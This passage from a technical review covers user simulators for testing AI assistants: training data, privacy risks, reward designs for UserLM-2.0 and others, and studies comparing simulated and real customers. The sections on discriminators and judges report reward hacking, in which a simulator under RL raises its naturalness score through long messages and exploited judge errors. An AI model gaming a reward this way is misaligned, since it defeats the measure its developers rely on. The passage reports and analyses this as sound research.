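One of the datasets used to train DAUS came from telephone calls in which customers booked, cancelled or rescheduled a car service, using an average of 3.4 words per turn. DAUS requested the right one of these three tasks in 99.5% of conversations, compared with 68.9% for Llama 2 prompted with two example dialogues. The gap was wider for the customer's transport arrangements, which DAUS got right 80.7% of the time and the prompted model 8.0%. DAUS also learned fillers such as "uhm" from the calls, as well as trade terms such as "waiter", meaning a customer who stays at the dealership during the service. Explaining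 the trade terms in a prompt did not work consistently.

On the public booking tasks, three annotators read 45 conversations by DAUS and 45 by Flan-T5, an older and smaller prompted model. They found invented information in 36% of the DAUS conversations and 73% of the Flan-T5 ones. DAUS repeated itself in a loop in 6% of conversations, compared with 69% for Flan-T5. These prompted models were much weaker than today's, so the size of DAUS's advantage is now mainly of historical interest.

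DAUS often failed to request a task that was missing from its training data. Trained without rescheduling examples, it requested the right task in 34% of conversations on an easy rescheduling test and in none on two hard ones. With all three tasks in the training data, it had done so in 86% to 97% of conversations. A shop that trains a simulator on its customers' return requests therefore cannot assume that it will also produce realistic complaints about late deliveries.

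### Synthetic messages as a substitute

A developer without records of real users' messages might ask a large model to write thousands of messages and train a simulator on them. The Stanford team behind HumanLM, another fine-tuned user simulator, spent about a month trying this. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua explain why they gave up.

One example is a Reddit post asking whether politics and social media are ruining the reader's life. A prompted model replied with a balanced comment. A more elaborate prompt made it take a side, but its reasons were much the same each time. Real commenters mocked the post, wrote about their feelings or discussed why Reddit had become so political. One objected that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

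The team then used reinforcement learning to train one model on 10,000 synthetic replies and another on about 10,000 real ones. The score measured how close in meaning the model's reply was to the reply in the data. With the same method and amount of computing, the score rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic replies but hardly changed for the one trained on real replies. A developer who saw only the synthetic result would have thought the method worked.

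To find out why, Wu and Khatua measured how probable each kind of reply was according to Qwen3-8B, a model trained on neither set. Replies written by GPT-4o-mini were about as probable as Qwen's own, even though different companies built the two models. Real replies were less probable and varied much more. Wu and Khatua conclude that training on synthetic replies keeps a simulator within the narrow range that language models already share.

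This explanation is plausible, but the experiment mainly shows that success on synthetic data can be misleading. The same training failed on real data too, so real data alone was not enough. In addition, the replies were Reddit comments, not messages to an assistant. Wu and Khatua limit the conclusion to their own case and suggest that a small amount of real data could help produce more varied synthetic messages by guiding how they are generated.

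### Whose messages the logs contain

UserLM-8b and the simulator by Suh and colleagues were both trained on WildChat, so they share its biases. To collect the data, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) offered free access to two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and required no account. About 76% of the conversations were with GPT-3.5. The researchers expect that many users worked in computing, and links on Reddit brought in others. Anonymity may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that the free service may have encouraged sensitive or forbidden requests.

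Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later edition of WildChat with about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest Copilot users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot conversations, while shopping made up 0.6% and 1.7%. Hicke and Tomlinson advise particular care when using WildChat to imitate average users. A simulator for the online shop that is trained on WildChat therefore learns from few shopping conversations and many creative writing ones.

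Logs can also stop representing a service's users as they age, even if every person in them behaves as before. Between April and September 2024, simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations. Individual users hardly changed their habits, and most of the shift came from newcomers who used the service differently.

Suh and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a simulator on older logs still helps when the assistant faces later conversations. They trained a second simulator on later WildChat conversations, in which users talked to different assistants, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the older simulator scored 82.8 out of 100 in conversations with the newer one, while the best assistant trained with a prompted simulator scored 76.8. The older logs were evidently still useful, but both simulators learned from users of the same free service, so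 the test doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other groups of users.

A company can avoid much of the problem by training on its own recent conversations, as Sekulić and colleagues did. It must then repeat the training as its customers change.

### Private information in the logs

People share private information with chatbots and support agents, and Gul and colleagues warn that any simulator fine-tuned on user data may reproduce it. For instance, a simulator might open a conversation with a real customer's name and telephone number.

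WildChat's users had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. Zhao and colleagues then used software to remove names, telephone numbers, email addresses and similar details. The software missed some, and according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), WildChat's creators removed more information after other researchers alerted them.

Deleting such details also doesn't make the writer anonymous. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed names and every explicit statement people had made about their own demographics. A language model could still infer the writer's country with an F1 score of 0.86 and their gender with a score of 0.76, often from the first 5% of their messages. The remaining clues are in the subject matter and phrasing, which a fine-tuned simulator is supposed to learn. Removing them would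 protect users but make the simulator less realistic.

Some developers respond by keeping the simulator private. Sekulić and colleagues published the version trained on public booking dialogues but withheld the car-service calls and the model trained on them. This protects customers, but outsiders cannot check the results or reuse the simulator. A prompted simulator avoids the problem if its prompt contains no customer records.

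### Particular groups of users

UserLM-8b represents a broad audience, which Naous and colleagues acknowledge can obscure differences between groups. For example, they note that people in the Middle East who speak English as a second language may phrase requests differently from people in the United States. They suggest further fine-tuning on messages from the group of interest, which should need less data than starting again.

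A well-trained simulator produces different users in different conversations, rather than one average person. But a group that makes up 0.5% of the logs contributes about 0.5% of the training examples, so the model can simulate that group badly with little effect on its overall perplexity. Even if it learns the group well, it will simulate such users no more often than they appear in the logs, and the tester can't request one by specifying a high-level intent.

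*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes an attempt to learn individual users' behaviour from logs. During training, a language model compares what a real user wrote with what four simulators would have written at the same point. It then writes commands that capture the difference, some about the user's general behaviour and others about style or the particular session. A second model learns to produce such commands, and a simulator is guided by them and by eight examples retrieved from similar sessions. The real messages are used to improve the simulator's instructions, which a tester can read and, in principle, change.

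### Losing the thread

UserLM-8b often fails to carry out its task, which is the most immediate problem for a tester. When Naous and colleagues had it hold conversations about programming and maths problems, its unfiltered messages were not good enough, so they added four rules. They blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words because too many messages began with them. They discarded messages that copied the intent the model was given or an earlier message, and those with fewer than 3 or more than 25 words, since long messages tended to reveal the whole problem at once. They also stopped the model from ending the conversation, so the experiment did not use one of the model's main advantages.

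Even with these rules, UserLM-8b conveyed only about 77% of the information in its intent, compared with 85% for a prompted GPT-4o. It also added requirements that weren't in the intent, such as a name for the function the assistant was writing, in 44% of conversations, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Real users do change and extend their requests, and Naous and colleagues count the additions as useful diversity. But in a test with a fixed correct answer, an assistant might fail because it did what the simulated user asked. As the assistant, GPT-4o solved fewer of the problems when UserLM-8b played the user, and some of that drop may come from missing or invented requirements.

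Longer tasks make the problem worse. Gul and colleagues found that UserLM-8b's coverage fell from 88% for intents with one requirement to 47% for those with seven. GPT-5.6-Sol's fell from 96% to 68%, while real users conveyed 99% of their seven requirements. Fewer than half of UserLM-8b's conversations were free of three basic faults: copying the intent, repeating an earlier message word for word, and switching to the assistant's role partway through. The 94% score for staying in the user's role is based on a single reply early in a conversation, so it does not measure how often the model fails later.

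Naous and colleagues blame the model's small size and expect larger models to need fewer rules. The evidence for this is weak so far. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator has 14 billion weights, yet its coverage fell from 88% to 40% over the same range of tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next real message, without checking whether the finished conversation conveyed everything the user wanted. Gul and colleagues add that check by training their simulator, UserLM-2.0, with reinforcement learning.

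## The case for training realism and task accuracy together

Prompted simulators usually convey the task but write like assistants, while fine-tuned simulators write more like users but leave out part of the task. Gul and colleagues argue that developers can avoid both faults by taking a fine-tuned model and using reinforcement learning to reward it for conveying everything the user wanted.

They released their simulator, UserLM-2.0, in October 2026. They started from the fine-tuned Llama model whose conversations passed their naturalness test 68.2% of the time. To train that model, they had filtered 3.2 million WildChat conversations down to 199,249. One filter dropped every conversation that mentioned four characters from a video game, to exclude a single prolific user.

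In the second stage, the simulator held eight conversations on each of about 10,000 task intents. The assistant was Qwen3.5-9B, a small openly available model, and its weights stayed fixed.

### Four rewards and two versions of the intent

Each conversation receives four scores:

- Coverage, which a language-model judge estimates, runs from 0 to 1.
- Naturalness is 1 if a discriminator rates the conversation as more likely real than simulated, and 0 otherwise.
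- Termination is +0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user ends it sooner, and 0 if the user never ends it.
- Quality is 0 if the conversation has any of the three basic faults (copying the intent, repeating a message or switching roles), and 1 otherwise.

The total is

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

so a conversation with one of the basic faults earns nothing, however well it does otherwise. Four invented conversations with the shoe customer, who has three requirements, show how the scores combine.

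| Conversation | Quality | Coverage | Naturalness | Termination | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conveys all three in a user's style, then ends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Conveys two in a user's style, then leaves | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.47 |
| Conveys all three in an assistant's style, then ends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies the intent word for word | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If these four conversations formed a group, their weights in training would be about +1.24, +0.32, −0.02 and −1.54. Training would push the simulator strongly towards the complete, natural conversation and slightly towards the one where the customer leaves early, because that one still scores above the group's average.

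The simulator receives an abstract version of the intent, like the summaries in UserLM-8b's training data, while the coverage judge receives a numbered list of the intent's requirements. If the simulator had the list too, it could get full coverage by paraphrasing it, and all its conversations about one intent would look alike.

The simulator must therefore be able to guess the requirements. A GPT model extracted detailed requirements from each real conversation, then rewrote them to remove any detail that isn't in the abstract intent, so coverage in this study measures whether the simulated user takes the expected steps, not whether it passes on exact facts. A simulated shoe customer could score high while giving the wrong order number.

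### A discriminator that keeps learning

The naturalness score borrows from generative adversarial networks, a technique from 2014 in which one network produces samples and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator is a small classifier with 395 million weights that reads the abstract intent and the user's messages, but not the assistant's. When Gul and colleagues included the assistant's messages, the discriminator could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style alone.

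In early experiments, the discriminator was trained once and then left unchanged. Within 75 training steps, the simulator had maximised its naturalness score by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Developers call this reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving at what the score is meant to measure.

They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps, taking half of its new examples from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training. The recent examples train it to detect the simulator's current patterns, and the older ones keep the simulator from returning to patterns that earlier discriminators missed. When they later tested every discriminator on conversations from every stage, the newer discriminators recognised most of the older simulated conversations.

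### Results

Gul and colleagues tested each simulator on 2,000 intents, with four conversations per intent. They call a conversation valid if it has none of the basic faults, ends with the stop signal, covers at least 80% of the requirements, and is classified as real by at least one of three detectors.

| Simulator | Coverage | Naturalness pass rate | Valid conversations | Cost per 100 valid ones |
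|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | $205.20 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | $0.16 |
| UserLM-2.0 before RL | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% | $0.19 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | $0.11 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | – |

On these measures, RL improved task accuracy a great deal and naturalness slightly. Coverage improved most where fine-tuned simulators had been weakest, rising from 59% to 79% for intents with seven requirements.

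UserLM-2.0 also matched the pace at which real users reveal their requirements more closely than any simulator it was compared with. Real users revealed 56% of their requirements in the first message, while two prompted models revealed 70% to 77%. The share of UserLM-2.0's messages that conveyed no requirement fell from 18.6% before RL to 4.3% after, compared with 6.9% for real users. It is still wordier than real users, with a median of 59 words per requirement compared with their 34.

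The cost column reflects differences in both the price per conversation and the share of conversations that are valid. A hundred conversations, including invalid ones, cost about $13.75 with GPT-5.6-Sol and about five cents with UserLM-2.0. The price of running a large commercial model thus accounts for a factor of about 270, and UserLM-2.0's higher share of valid conversations accounts for a factor of seven. The estimates exclude the cost of the judges and detectors that a tester needs to find the valid conversations.

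Only 80.2% of real conversations were valid. About 12% failed the quality check, either because people sometimes repeat themselves or because the judge made mistakes. A tester who keeps only valid conversations therefore applies a standard that about one in five real conversations would fail.

### Why some naturalness rewards backfired

Gul and colleagues also trained versions with other naturalness rewards. Before RL, 68.2% of conversations passed and 27.8% were valid.

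| Naturalness reward | Pass rate | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator, retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language-model judge, picking the real conversation from a pair | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Language-model judge, scoring from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Discriminator, trained once | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Three of the rewards for sounding natural made the simulator sound less natural than it did with no such reward. The judge that compared pairs of conversations had picked the real one only 71% of the time on the examples used to choose its prompt. Reinforcement learning produces thousands of conversations and reinforces those that score highly, even when the judge is wrong, so the simulator learns to repeat what the judge mistakenly rewards. With the language-model judges, average message length eventually reached as much as 400 words. The simulator trained against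 the fixed discriminator settled into a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the discriminator accepted.

A simulator trained with no naturalness reward still became less natural than it was before RL, even though it had no faulty judge of style to exploit. This is probably because long, thorough messages are an easy way to score well on coverage.

Without the coverage and termination rewards, coverage still reached 89.8%. The discriminator receives the intent as input, and real users nearly always do what their intent describes, so an unfinished conversation is easier to identify as simulated. Removing only the termination reward left coverage and the pass rate about as high as in the full version, but the share of conversations that ended with the stop signal dropped from 82.8% to 32.6%, and validity fell to 18.1%. Much of UserLM-2.0's advantage in valid conversations therefore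 comes from ending them at the right time. A tester who ends every conversation after a fixed number of turns would gain less from using the model.

### Whether RL kept the messages natural

Gul and colleagues write that RL improved task accuracy without sacrificing naturalness. That conclusion depends on the rule that a conversation passes if any one of the three detectors accepts it. The detectors' average scores are less favourable.

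| Detector | Before RL | After RL | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the simulator being tested | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Trained on all the simulators together | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Pangram | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |

The first two rows give the average probability, in percent, that a conversation is real. The Pangram row gives the percentage of text that Pangram classifies as human-written.

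After RL, two detectors recognised the conversations more easily, and only Pangram's score improved. RL seems to have removed some of the general assistant style that Pangram detects, but added new patterns that a classifier trained on UserLM-2.0's output soon learns. On the strictest test, UserLM-2.0 also did worse than the older UserLM-8b, which scored 12.7.

More complete conversations may give a detector more to work with, but that can't fully explain the lower scores. On tasks with a single requirement, coverage was already 97% and rose only to 99%, yet the strictest score fell from 45 to 23.

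These regularities may not matter in practice, because a detector can use any difference, including those that don't change how the assistant behaves, which testers don't care about. The study didn't compare how assistants perform with UserLM-2.0 and with people, so it doesn't show whether the regularities matter. It also used the same assistant for training and testing, and covered only ordinary chat, where the assistant had no tools or customer database.

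### What happens when a tester keeps only the valid conversations

Discarding the invalid conversations would leave a tester with a larger share of simple tasks, because the simulator produces valid conversations much more often on those. The table gives the percentage of valid conversations by the number of requirements in the intent.

| Requirements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
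| GPT-5.6-Sol | 35 | 11 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM-2.0 before RL | 85 | 58 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91 | 74 | 50 | 32 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Real users | 88 | 90 | 76 | 68 | 82 | 79 | 82 |

Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations with UserLM-2.0 for each number of requirements from one to seven. Of these 700 conversations, 91 + 74 + 50 + 32 + 37 + 24 + 13 = 321 are valid. One-requirement tasks make up 14% of all the conversations but 28% of the valid ones, while the share with seven requirements falls from 14% to 4%. In the researchers' own test set, 202 of the 2,000 tasks had one requirement, and their share would double from about 10% to 20%.

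This can overstate the assistant's success rate. For example, an assistant might succeed at 95% of tasks with one requirement and lose ten percentage points with each further requirement, down to 35% at seven. Its true average over the seven levels would be 65%, but its average measured on the 321 valid conversations would be 76%.

The distortion would be worse with the other simulators. One-requirement tasks would make up 42% of the valid conversations from the earlier version of UserLM-2.0 and 66% of those from GPT-5.6-Sol. So RL reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

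A tester can correct the mix by giving more weight to valid conversations at the levels where they are rare, or by repeating each task until it produces one. A task with seven requirements needs about eight attempts on average, which takes very little compute with a small simulator. Neither correction brings back the customers who leave before explaining everything they need, because the filter excludes them, as Shim and colleagues' checker does.

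### Adversarial training for a mental-health chatbot

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) had already used a retrained discriminator, with better results on the strict kind of test. It simulated users of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 real sessions. With the largest dataset, the model relied on common phrases and was less varied than after training on 40,000 sessions.

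Their discriminator estimates after every user message how likely the session is to be real. The reward for message t is the change in the log-odds:

rₜ = log(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)) − log(pₜ₋₁ / (1 − pₜ₋₁))

where pₜ is the estimated probability after that message. A message that lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.2 receives about −1.39. The program finds the two worst messages in a session and has the simulator write eight alternatives for each. Training then teaches the simulator to prefer the best alternative to a poor one. The researchers ran three rounds of this, with a new discriminator in each. Between rounds the simulator learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which gives it less opportunity to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

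Zhu and colleagues scored the discriminators from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect detection). After ten turns, the score was 80 for the fine-tuned simulator and 34 for the third-round version, even though each discriminator had trained on the simulator it was judging. When team members compared real and simulated sessions, they picked the real one 67% of the time at first and 55% at the end, where guessing would give 50%.

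The larger model or the use of paired alternatives may explain why adversarial training helped here on the test where UserLM-2.0 got worse, but no experiment has separated their effects. A conflict between naturalness and coverage does not fully explain the difference, because the version of UserLM-2.0 trained without coverage and termination rewards scored only 2.7 on that test.

The more realistic simulator also predicted the chatbot's failures better. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between failure rates in simulated and real sessions was 0.53 after fine-tuning, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 14 versions, but they matter to testers, who need simulated failures to predict real ones.

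This method does not reward finishing a task. When the researchers applied it to the MultiWOZ booking dialogues, the share of conversations that the simulator counted as successful dropped from 98.3% to 93.0%. They suggest that the simulated users had become less compliant, like real users. The simulator may also have lost track of its task more often, a problem that UserLM-2.0's coverage reward addresses.

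### Rewarding difficult behaviour

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, combined realism and task accuracy in one reward for simulated customers. The researchers first trained their models on a very large collection of human conversations, then used 2,155 conversations in which people had noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's replies. A language model sorted the difficult behaviour in these conversations into 13 types, such as adding requirements late or judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

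During RL, the simulator plays a customer with one of these behaviours, or with none. A judge scores whether the behaviour appears (e), whether it comes at a suitable point (p), how natural the customer sounds (n) and whether the customer sticks to the facts of the case (c):

r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

The reward is halved if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of showing it, for example if an impatient shoe customer writes "I am becoming impatient with this process" rather than "just refund it". Prompted simulators often make this mistake, and UserLM-2.0's rewards do not address it.

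Facts count for a tenth of the total reward, so a simulated customer who gets the facts of the case wrong but does everything else perfectly still earns 0.9. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee consistency. They also mention UserIDA, a simulator that learns explicit control over what the user is trying to do at each point.

On RealUserSim, a benchmark that compares simulated conversations with human ones, the larger MIMESIS model scored 94.0 and the best prompted model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. Most of the gain came from how the simulated users paced the conversation and released information. The lead was much smaller on SOUL-Index, a broader set of simulation tasks, at 65.7 to 64.9. The SOUL-Index result is also weaker evidence than the RealUserSim result because MIMESIS had trained on SOUL's tasks.

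### A judge that did work

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, improved a simulator with a language-model judge, the method that had failed for UserLM-2.0. Their judge sees a person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two candidate replies, one real and one simulated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems more likely to be the person's own, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

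r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so the simulator gains nothing from scores above 5. Without this cap, early versions had learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones. A separate penalty applies to replies much longer or shorter than the real reply.

Several differences could explain the better result. The judge had 397 billion parameters, versus 9 billion for the judges that failed in the UserLM-2.0 experiments. The length penalty blocked the very long messages that those judges had encouraged. The simulator also had to produce only one reply at a time and had examples of the person's writing to imitate. The evidence therefore counts only against small judges used without such limits.

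The researchers also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chat conversations, they chose the simulated one 49% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 57% after RL with the Turing reward. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the fine-tuned model was already within one percentage point of that, and RL made its replies seem more human than real ones. Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat the increase as an improvement. The gain is clearer for Reddit comments, where the figure rose from 41% to 50%. The study did not measure whether simulated users completed tasks, so it is evidence only about realism.

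### Hidden states and ratings

HumanLM, the Stanford simulator mentioned earlier, is rewarded for describing the user's state behind a message. A real comment on a news story may combine sympathy for victims, disagreement with a policy and sarcasm. Three simulated comments that each match a different one of these could earn the same overall score, so the score wouldn't show which part the model got right. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also has the model describe the user's state along one of six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or manner of communicating. A judge scores each description against the real comment. When the model later writes a comment, it first reasons about these states.

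In a study with 111 people, each participant wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the most similar to the participant's own in 41.4% of cases. The figure was 30.6% for the same base model without HumanLM's training and 27.9% for a version trained with RL only on overall similarity. The benefit was much smaller for conversations with assistants, where Wu and colleagues measured a 4.3% relative improvement over the best alternative, compared with an average of 16.3% across six kinds of text. The only version they have released was trained on Reddit opinions. Just 0.2% of its conversations were valid in the UserLM-2.0 tests, but this is weak evidence about the method because the model had not been trained for that task.

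In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator assesses the assistant's last reply before it writes the next message. The assistant never sees this assessment, which includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the user will criticise, praise or continue. The simulator learns to write these assessments through supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, and the researchers use RL only to train an assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the assessments in the training data, so they are a model's guesses about what users thought, whereas MIMESIS learned from people's own notes.

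The assessments made simulated messages statistically more like real ones at two of three model sizes, but these simulators were slightly less reliable than ordinary fine-tuned ones at criticising the assistant at the right moments. The ratings may be more useful to testers than the messages. On the 909 SimulatorArena conversations, the mid-sized simulator's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. Ordinary fine-tuned simulators don't give ratings, so testers who use them need a separate judge to estimate user satisfaction.

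## The case for checking every simulator against people

The developers of a simulator can usually show that it resembles people in some respect, for example that it fools a detector or writes messages of the right length. But a shop testing its assistant needs to know whether the assistant succeeds with customers about as often as it does with the simulator. Few developers have made that comparison, although Dou and colleagues made a similar one with users' ratings and Zhu and colleagues with one chatbot's failure rates.

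Zhou and colleagues argue that doing well with a simulator shows only that an assistant can handle that simulator. In their view, a claim about real users needs evidence from people, whether the developers prompted the simulator, fine-tuned it or trained it with rewards. Agreement between several simulators makes a result more credible, but it can't replace evidence from people, because the simulators may share faults.

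### People in the customer's place

The main evidence for this view comes from a study released in March 2026 and later revised, in which Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 airline and retail tasks. They recruited participants living in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant read a customer's instruction, chatted with the agent, ended the conversation when the task seemed finished and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations.

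The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was always the agent, and the same program checked the company's database afterwards, so only the model playing the customer changed.

The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. A developer who relied on those models would expect about three failures for every five that occurred with people.

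Four of the 31 models, including UserLM-8b and HumanLM, were specially trained to simulate users or sound human. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, which is consistent with the low coverage that Gul and colleagues measured. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. A simulator that is too cooperative but forgets part of its task could even match the human success rate by accident.

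### The User-Sim Index

For this reason Zhou and colleagues also measured how the simulated customers behaved. They combined six scores into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behaviour:

- communication style (D1), such as message length and politeness
- information pattern (D2), such as how much the customer reveals at the start
- clarification (D3), such as expressing doubt or asking what the agent means
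- reaction to errors (D4), such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan

Each behaviour score is the average of several comparisons between a simulator's value M and the human value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. The Dice score, which is 100 when the two values are equal, is 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0), or 6.7 out of 100.

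The fifth score compares task outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on the agent's average success with all the simulators, and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_sim(b) − p_people(b)|

Here n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and the two p terms are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Comparing success rates at each level reveals errors that cancel in the overall average. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones with a simulator, but at 80% and 60% with people. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, both averages are 70%, yet the ECE is 0.10.

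The sixth score, Eval, measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's. The index is the plain average:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

The table shows a selection of the results, with calibration as 100 × (1 − ECE).

| Simulator | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Calibration | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
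| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

People scored below 100 because the three groups of participants differed from one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, an openly available Chinese model, scored highest of the 31 simulators but was still almost 17 points below people.

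Zhou and colleagues also tried five of the simulators with a different agent, Gemini-3.1-Pro. The simulators ranked in the same order, except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been nearly tied, swapped places. But the researchers had no conversations between people and this agent, so they compared the simulators with people who had talked to GPT-5.2.

### How the simulated customers differed

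The largest difference was in style. People used words such as "please" or "thanks" in 15.3% of their messages, and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number, and later thanked the agent for its help.

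Simulators also supplied information more readily than people did. In the air purifier task, the simulated customer finished in three messages, while the participant took eight and at one point could only say "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. UserLM-8b supplied more than most simulators, giving 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. This is surprising for a model trained on real users' messages. It may be because UserLM-8b learned from short summaries of what users wanted, whereas τ-bench's instructions are full of order numbers and addresses that it can copy.

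The third difference is in how often people and simulators expressed doubt. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of messages, twice the human rate of 7.3%. When a participant wanted to exchange a luggage set for a red one, they asked whether that was possible and then gave their name and ZIP code. In the same task, GPT-4o wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck" and that it was crossing its fingers. UserLM-8b, by contrast, rarely expressed doubt, and it used phrases such as "definitely" in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

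People were also blunter when something went wrong. In an airline task, the agent looked up a reservation that didn't match the trip the customer had described. The human participant refused to confirm the changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for not knowing the right number, then told the agent to add three bags to the mismatched reservation.

Zhou and colleagues describe the combined effect as an "easy mode" for the agent. This is a reasonable explanation for the higher success rates, but they did not vary the behaviours separately, so they can't say how much each contributed.

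### Simulators as raters

Developers also use language models to judge how satisfied a user would be, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's survey answers with those of the participants for the same conversations. The model rated the experience too highly. Its average rating of how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than people's, on a scale that spans only two points. Its rating of whether the customer would use the agent again was 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

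This is compatible with the strong correlations that Dou and colleagues found between GPT-4o's ratings and people's, because a constant difference doesn't affect a correlation. A model that adds one point to every rating can still rank assistants correctly, but a shop can't use the model's ratings to predict how many customers would come back.

Part of the difference in how human the agent seemed may come from the way Zhou and colleagues displayed the conversations. Their chat window showed some of the agent's reasoning and database searches, and some participants said this made its answers seem long-winded. A shop's customers would normally see only the replies.

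Checking the database doesn't measure satisfaction either. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. In 33% of those it marked as successes, they said that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these disagreements arise because the program gives full marks when an agent correctly refuses a request that breaks the company's rules, even though the customer leaves without what they wanted. Others arise because customers can't see the database. If the agent refunds the shoes to the wrong card and says that everything is done, the customer may leave satisfied and discover the problem a week later. A developer therefore needs both the program's results and people's judgments.

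### Which people the simulator resembles

The participants in that study were mostly white and mostly native English speakers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated customers represent some groups better than others.

The study used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. To measure difficulty, the researchers ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. They also removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions. Each participant did four of the tasks with the same agent.

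The researchers recruited nine groups, most with about 40 people. Six were in the United States, covering three age ranges each of white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The other three were people aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria.

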